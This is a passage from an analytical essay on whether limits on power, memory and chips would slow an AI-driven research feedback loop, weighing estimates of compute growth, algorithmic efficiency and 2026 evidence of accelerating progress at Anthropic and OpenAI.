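Newer processors do more calculations with the same electricity, so computing capacity can grow faster than the power supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months.

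| | Computation, growth per year | Power, growth per year | Computation per watt, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, to 2025 | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.3× |
| Largest single site, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |

A developer that couldn't get any more electricity could still increase its computing capacity by 30% to 40% a year by replacing old processors with new ones. A processor four years newer would do about three times as much computation on the same power. This works only if the developer can buy the replacements, so it doesn't help much when memory is scarce too. It also means switching off machines that still work.

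Better efficiency delays a power shortage but does not prevent one. If the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt improves by 35% a year, the power it needs grows about 1.85-fold a year. Starting from 20 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, AI would need about 17 more gigawatts that year, 32 in 2027 and 58 in 2028. The 2028 increase is more than GE Vernova and Siemens Energy now deliver to all their customers in a year. On this rough calculation, power becomes a much tighter limit towards the end of the decade than it was in 2026.

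### The scarcest input

An AI server needs memory, processors, links and power, so the scarcest of them sets how many new servers can start running each year. Suppose that in one year suppliers make 12 million processors, enough memory for 10 million and enough optical parts for 13 million, and that new data centres have power for 11 million. Developers could then use only 10 million of the new processors, and more power or optical parts wouldn't change that. Ten per cent more memory would raise the number to 11 million, and after that power would be the limit.

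A teaching calculator on a Stanford course website uses the same rule, although the inputs aren't really independent, according to the site. Developers can also change how much of each input a server uses. Nvidia, for example, has considered shorter memory stacks, and data centre operators short of power can choose the most efficient chips.

During a power shortage, finished processors pile up in warehouses, and capacity jumps when the next building opens. A memory shortage creates no such stockpile, because manufacturers can't finish processors without memory.

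CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI processors, showed no sign of such a pile-up in 2025. It said in May that it took about three months to bring delivered hardware into service, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If its buildings had lacked power, the wait should have grown. But this is only one company, and it can time its orders so that hardware arrives when its buildings are ready.

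### How fast total capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives the most widely quoted estimate of growth in total AI computing capacity, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 90% range is 2.7 to 4.1, which corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months.

To get this figure, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each major designer has sold every quarter, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts these chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for instance, can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch then fits a trend to the quarterly totals. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock of chips grows at the same rate.

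Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that this method doesn't account for retired chips, which makes little difference while most of the stock is new. The method also counts chips when suppliers deliver them, which may be months before they start running. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

Peak arithmetic also overstates usable computing capacity when memory is scarce. The industry's demand for HBM, measured in bits, was on course to grow by a little over 70% in 2026, while sales of new computing power were growing about 2.5-fold a year. Each bit of new memory therefore had to support about 50% more computing power than a year earlier. This may not matter much for training, but memory often limits how fast agents with long contexts can run.

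In its latest update, in October 2026, Epoch AI reported somewhat lower growth. The computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The earlier trend included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia began to record sales of its Rubin processors. Shipments of Google's chips did not slow. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

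### If output stopped growing

Suppose supply became completely inelastic, so that factories kept making the same amount of computing power each year. If the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, it might have gone from 100 units to 330 in the last year of that growth. The factories would then keep adding 230 units a year.

| Years after the freeze | Stock with flat output | Growth that year | Stock if 3.3-fold growth had continued |
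|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | | 330 |
| 1 | 560 | 1.7× | 1,090 |
| 2 | 790 | 1.4× | 3,600 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 1.3× | 11,900 |

So hardware would keep growing, but after three years there would be less than a tenth as much as under the old trend. In the ceiling argument, the highest possible pace of research is proportional to research compute, so it would have risen threefold instead of 36-fold.

The result depends a little on the starting point. Sales rise during the year, so if output froze at the latest quarter's level, the stock would double in the first year, then grow 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. With the more recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow 1.6-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.3-fold over the three years.

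The table also leaves out retirements, which hardly matter at first but would become important in a long freeze. If processors lasted five years, the stock could never exceed five years' output, or 1,150 units, about 3.5 times its starting level.

An actual shortage would probably be milder than this. Factories that made the same number of processors each year would still add more computing power each year, because each generation is faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per chip improved 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total stock of computing power would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. If faster chips needed proportionally more memory, the 50% to 60% growth in HBM shipments that TrendForce projects for 2027 would lead to about the same first-year figure. A memory shortage of the kind forecasters expect would therefore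 still let the world's AI computing power roughly double in a year.

### Outbidding other users

One developer's computing capacity can grow much faster than the world's total. A developer with 12% of the 330 units would have about 40. If it bought 30% of the new hardware during the freeze, leaving less for the others, it would add 69 units and grow 2.7-fold in the first year, while the world's stock grew 1.7-fold.

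AI developers already gain computing capacity by renting existing data centres, which is much quicker than building new ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Colossus 1, in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the price of the deal at up to $15 billion a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that rental prices for AI processors had risen by about 30% so far that year, and it thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. It also estimates that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Several of them rent out much of what they own, which means that much of the world's AI hardware can change users by contract.

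Leading developers can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world total for long. Epoch AI considers two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Money loops can't pay for that unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

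In a sudden software explosion, the leading developer might try to rent as much AI hardware as it could. OpenAI already used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would have multiplied its compute only seven- to tenfold, or about three doublings.

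## Whether better algorithms depend on more computing

A developer can gain only a limited amount of compute by outbidding others for hardware, so a much larger jump in capability would have to come mostly from better algorithms. But researchers need compute to find those algorithms, and they may need more compute to benefit from them, because some methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones. A hardware shortage could slow software progress in either way.

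### What AI companies' spending suggests

The claim that scarce compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Epoch AI borrowed its value from American factories, whereas Whitfill and Wu estimated it from the choices of AI companies. They assumed that each company buys whatever mix of staff and compute gets its research done most cheaply. As compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses more compute per person, and σ measures how much more:

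ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a calculation.

Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Much of the data is rough. The headcounts include people who don't do research. The wages come from financial statements only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

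With research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. If that is right, there is no ceiling, and enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run (test runs about as large as those that produce the company's released models). The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

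An invented example shows how both answers can come from the same history. Suppose a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and the company's research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 400-fold. Measured in calculations, compute per researcher rose 400-fold as its relative price fell tenfold, so σ is log 400 ÷ log 10, or 2.6. But a test run as large as the company's biggest model now takes 400 times as many calculations at a tenth of the price, so it costs 40 times as much. The company still runs as many of these tests per researcher as before, which means the 40-fold price rise hasn't led it to replace any experiments with researchers, so σ is zero.

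Statistically, the change adds one control variable, the amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that this control should not have changed σ if the first model were right. It changed σ enormously, so the first model probably leaves out something important. But the second model has worse data, and its result depends heavily on an assumption.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so under this assumption it never changes, however much compute each experiment needs. That pushes the estimate of σ towards zero, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second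 model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive than it looks, because setting research compute at a third of training compute puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

They repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Data | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
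| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and 2.58 is above it. At 0.89 the ceiling would return, though it would be high, at over 300 times today's pace if compute makes up half of the input to research and about 30 times if it makes up two thirds. The near-frontier estimates are also imprecise. Once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the margin of error around −0.10 extends to about 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used. So the data are consistent with research that can't speed up at all without more compute, and also with research that could still run five times as fast.

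### How large the tests need to be

The two estimates of σ differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers may be able to learn from much smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, researchers can run 1,000 times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving like this doesn't affect σ or whether progress can keep accelerating, because each experiment still has to grow as training runs do. The saving would matter if it kept growing as AI researchers got better at learning from small experiments.

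People who train large models report that small tests are often misleading. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other changes are useful mainly at large scale. Training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important with models of GPT-4's size.

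Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI, which published the work, reports that his own team had enough compute to test multi-headed attention (which uses several sets of keys and values in each layer) but not a full mixture-of-experts model.

An explosion on fixed hardware would avoid one obstacle from the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, when near-frontier experiments needed more and more computing because companies kept making their training runs larger. A developer with no new chips would have to stop enlarging its runs, so the computing needed for each experiment would stop rising. The developer could also run more of these experiments by using better algorithms to shrink its training runs, though each new model would then be less capable than it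 could have been.

### Where research compute goes

The assumed ratio may be far off, judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it estimated research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. The largest was GPT-4.5's, which it thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of about $400 million, out of roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. Since final runs accounted for so little of the $5 billion, much of what OpenAI called training must have been something else, such as trial runs. OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates training from research.

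Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not bias their estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it probably changed. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas OpenAI had typically used about 100 times as much for each full generation as for the last. OpenAI's total compute was meanwhile growing about fourfold a year.

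Some of this spending may be necessary only for the companies that go first. A company that follows the leaders can copy what works, so it should need fewer experiments and be able to put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's share for final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls by nearly half when the company's video models are excluded. Z.ai's share was only a little higher than OpenAI's. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but neither follower seems to have avoided the need for experiments.

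A large share of spending doesn't show that compute is irreplaceable either. A company might spend nine tenths of its budget on something it could partly do without if the price rose. Its response to price changes is more informative, and the price of AI labour has recently changed a lot.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had risen 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, OpenAI was giving up about a tenth of the compute it could have used for experiments. It presumably thought the agents' work was worth more than the experiments they displaced.

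This doesn't mean that σ is high. The agents may mostly have replaced work by human staff, which isn't evidence about whether thinking can replace experiments. And a company that starts with almost no agents would add some even if agents were useless without experiments. A continued rise in the share after agents had become plentiful would be better evidence that they can replace experiments.

### An experiment with random budgets

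Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Random budgets would separate the effect of compute from that of talent, which the companies' record can't do.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could vary each team's labour and compute. They expect this to be expensive, so they also offer two cheaper options. A company could vary the number of AI agents instead of people, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

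Asking about a doubling of researchers is unlikely to reveal much. If researchers and compute carry equal weight, doubling the researchers would raise research output by 41% when σ is 1 and by 33% when σ is 0.5. Few managers could tell those apart, and the difference becomes obvious only with much more labour. A company can give a team 100 times as many agents, which it can't do with people, so the version with AI labour would be more informative as well as cheaper. Its main weakness is that agents with poor judgement could waste their experiments, which would look like a shortage of compute.

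The experiment would also have to include some very large compute budgets. Otherwise it would measure how well researchers improve small models, and the dispute is mostly about large ones. Only a handful of companies have enough compute to run such an experiment.

### How fast efficiency has improved

A better algorithm found using existing chips helps a software explosion only if it also works well on those chips. Past progress is hard to interpret on this point because training runs were growing the whole time.

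Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a threefold improvement for pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold for training as a whole, and Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 is tenfold.

| Gain per year | Time to double | Gain over five years |
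|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 240× |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | 530× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

Choosing tenfold a year instead of threefold about doubles the estimated return to research. A return of 0.6 would become about 1.3, which is enough for the feedback loop to accelerate.

All three numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold around its own guess, and the 95% range for Ho and colleagues' estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. One common method is to compare models of similar ability to see how fast the compute needed to train them falls. The result can be badly wrong when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, came out about a month later, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold.

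Epoch AI's figure is higher partly because it also includes improvements to post-training, the later phases that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Epoch AI still finds the figure hard to explain. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured gain came from better training data and from a few methods that became more valuable as training runs grew.

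### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

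The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways to split text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap unexplained.

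Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach an easy target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the size of training runs in 2023, about 10^22 calculations, their results give these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023's scale |
|---|---|
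| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The second row covers a correction to how developers use extra compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of weights. Following the old advice wasted more compute in larger runs. The changes in the first two rows together account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. For runs of 10^16 calculations, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues think all algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade.

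Measured progress can therefore continue without new inventions. If developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more and more compute, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. Progress relative to an ordinary transformer would be zero, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient.

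The weakest part of this work is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 calculations, so the figures for 2023 assume that the trend continues through a further 100,000-fold increase in computing. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs for large runs, which may exaggerate the transformer's lead. The work stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Still, the direct measurements show the transformer's advantage growing with scale, and the estimates would have to be far off for scale to be unimportant.

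Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the true dependence may be even stronger. It cites one study in which mixture-of-experts models were seven times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^22 calculations, and another in which they were 20 times as efficient at 10^20. In both studies, the advantage grew with scale. Reinforcement learning probably needs scale as well, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it.

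Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations. Nearly all the progress at that fixed scale came from the transformer. Without it, the doubling time is far longer, so on this evidence a software explosion on fixed chips would need frequent inventions as important as the transformer.

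If this is right, limits on the size of training runs would also work better than their designers expect. Forethought mentions a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 calculations. Its designers worry that efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would achieve as much as a run about 240 times larger today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would achieve as much as a run about 25 times larger.

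### Algorithms that have to wait for hardware

In the simplest account of AI progress, capability depends only on effective compute, C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme form of scale dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that point they are too advanced for the available compute, and capability stays at T² until T rises. The units in this example are arbitrary:

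| Situation | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Algorithms improve twofold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve another tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Training compute then doubles | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the algorithms ten times better without raising capability. In the fourth, doubling the compute raises capability fourfold because it also lets the developer use more of those algorithmic improvements. Nobody claims that this formula describes real AI, but if real AI behaved similarly, a capability explosion would require more hardware, even with σ well above 1 and an unlimited supply of ideas.

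A shortage could then delay an explosion but make it more sudden. If unused algorithms built up while chips were scarce, a developer that later increased its training compute tenfold would gain 100-fold. New memory factories opening in 2028 could cause a similar jump. However, unused algorithms might never build up, because researchers couldn't check that they worked until they had the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the past pattern would continue. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of what they had. DeepSeek offers some precedent. Epoch AI notes that the company had limited access to hardware and found ways to reach frontier performance without frontier compute.

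On the other hand, university researchers have had little compute for years, so they have had good reason to look for methods that help in small runs. Despite that effort, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale are modest. AI systems doing research might do much better, but the record so far gives little reason to think such methods are easy to find.

Scale dependence could even make a software explosion more likely if it began later. Forethought describes pools of algorithms that become available as compute grows. There might be many more useful methods to find if the explosion began when training runs used 10^32 calculations than if it began at 10^27, about the size of the largest runs in 2026. This is speculative, since nobody knows what the later pools contain.

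### How large the bias is

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes past returns to research look too high, but argues that the error is small if companies measure their progress often.

His example uses invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 calculations, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 calculations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 to match that smaller model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute. Measured in doublings of efficiency, about a quarter of the apparent progress came from the increase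 in scale.

The transformer shows why frequent measurement can help. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 calculations to 26-fold at 3×10^16. Suppose a new method gained from scale at that rate while training runs grew fivefold a year. A company that measured the method's benefit three months after discovering it would overstate the benefit by 18%. A measurement after one year would be nearly twice the true figure, and one after five years would be nearly 30 times the true figure. Estimates that compare today's models with those of a decade ago are therefore much more prone to this error than a company's own quarterly measurements.

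Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, though, and frequent measurement isn't always enough. In the extreme formula, if algorithms and compute both rise from 100 to 110, capability rises from 10,000 to 12,100. The old algorithms would have needed 121 units of compute to reach that level, so the new ones appear to be 10% more efficient. But with the original 100 units of compute, the new algorithms do no better than the old ones. All of the measured gain came from scale. Measuring every week would not change that, because compute would still have grown a little between measurements.

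The reply therefore works for new methods that already help at the current scale and help somewhat more later, but not for those that become useful only once enough compute is available. Davidson's correction would show which is happening, because it requires companies to test their new algorithms with the old amount of compute. He asks them to publish such data. Until they do, his conclusion that the effect is small is plausible for gradual improvements but unproven for methods that need more compute to be useful at all.

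### Better data

Some software progress may need very little extra compute because it comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

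With 10^19 calculations, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of 1.9-fold a year.

That is slower than any of the three headline estimates, but Patel and Han measured it with compute held fixed, as it would be in a software explosion. It implies a doubling time of about 13 months, the same as Forethought's figure. The match is partly coincidence, because most of the progress in Forethought's figure comes from the transformer, which was already in use in 2019, and most of the progress in Patel and Han's comes from data that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Still, Patel and Han's result is good evidence that efficiency at a fixed, small scale kept improving after the transformer.

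The main improvement in data was better selection. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers used a trained program to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

Improving training data could suit automated researchers, who can train small models on different selections of text and keep whatever works best. They could also write new training material or design tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would. But selection can't keep getting more out of a fixed body of text indefinitely, and having models write new text uses inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pretraining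 text to give a one-time boost, and think that data for the later phases of training may be easier to keep producing.

It is unclear how much of the 12-fold gain would carry over to a large model. Patel and Han's largest runs were about 100 million times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's. The two suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it can't absorb much, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times, which helps less than training on new ones. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. However, the test probably underestimates the gains from better model designs, since many were meant to keep very large runs stable or affordable, which brings little benefit at 10^19 calculations.

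Automated researchers working on data could therefore still need large experiments. If they tested filters only on small models, they might choose one that made a frontier model worse.

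## What measured AI progress shows about the feedback loop

AI companies rarely publish experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more hardware, but in late 2026 two of them released data on how fast their models were improving. Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its internal records, and OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since 2022. Some measure of progress sped up at both companies, but the causes are harder to establish because both kept adding hardware throughout.

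### An inspection at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

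METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores or may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

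Part of the gain could be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a one-time improvement when the company introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, with the same pace of progress before and after. The scores of unreleased models rule out a jump as the only change. But dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump fits quite well if the pace also rose to 1.63 times its earlier level. A larger model usually takes more training compute, so a jump of this kind would depend partly on hardware.

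METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

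METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of experimental compute or, if it did, how it ruled one out.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The agreement is reassuring, but both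 organisations were working from much of the same data. The public evidence alone supports a speed-up of about one and a half times as well as it supports a doubling.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model (one that has finished pretraining but not the later phases) predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the developer records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity over N tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

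log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69. At 60%, it is 0.51.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) left out OpenAI's latest internal model and fitted two straight lines to the rest of the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability of a typical correct token rose by 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates of the increase in the rate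 range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend.

A faster fall in loss is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor as effective compute grows, and each further drop of the same size takes more doublings of compute than the last. If those laws held throughout, the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models must have doubled more than seven times as often after the break as before it.

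That comparison reflects the slowness of the earlier years as much as the speed of the latest one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year for much of that time, so it must have had the means to train better base models. Its gains came mostly from post-training and from models that reason at length.

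If the lines run from late 2022 to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.07 in the 39 months before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over the four years is 0.047 a year. The 2026 rate is 3.3 times this average, which is still fast but much less than seven times.

The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some improvement in the slow years if OpenAI didn't correct for it. But GPT-4o came out nearly two years before loss began to fall so fast in 2026, so the new tokens can't explain the faster fall.

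### Delayed gains and unused compute

A fairly ordinary explanation for the break, proposed in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After the fix, the company could apply two years of human research together and use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

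Anthropic's data give some support to the idea that OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 because of a backlog of delayed improvements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, if AI assistance were the main cause of the change at OpenAI, a similar change should appear at Anthropic, where METR thinks AI was already speeding up research a great deal. A backlog explains why the change is clearer at OpenAI, which had fallen behind.

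AI assistance could still have contributed, perhaps by helping OpenAI fix its pretraining, and Anthropic's loss did fall somewhat faster. But if gw is right, the most dramatic evidence of acceleration in 2026 partly reflects delayed gains from hardware that OpenAI already had.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

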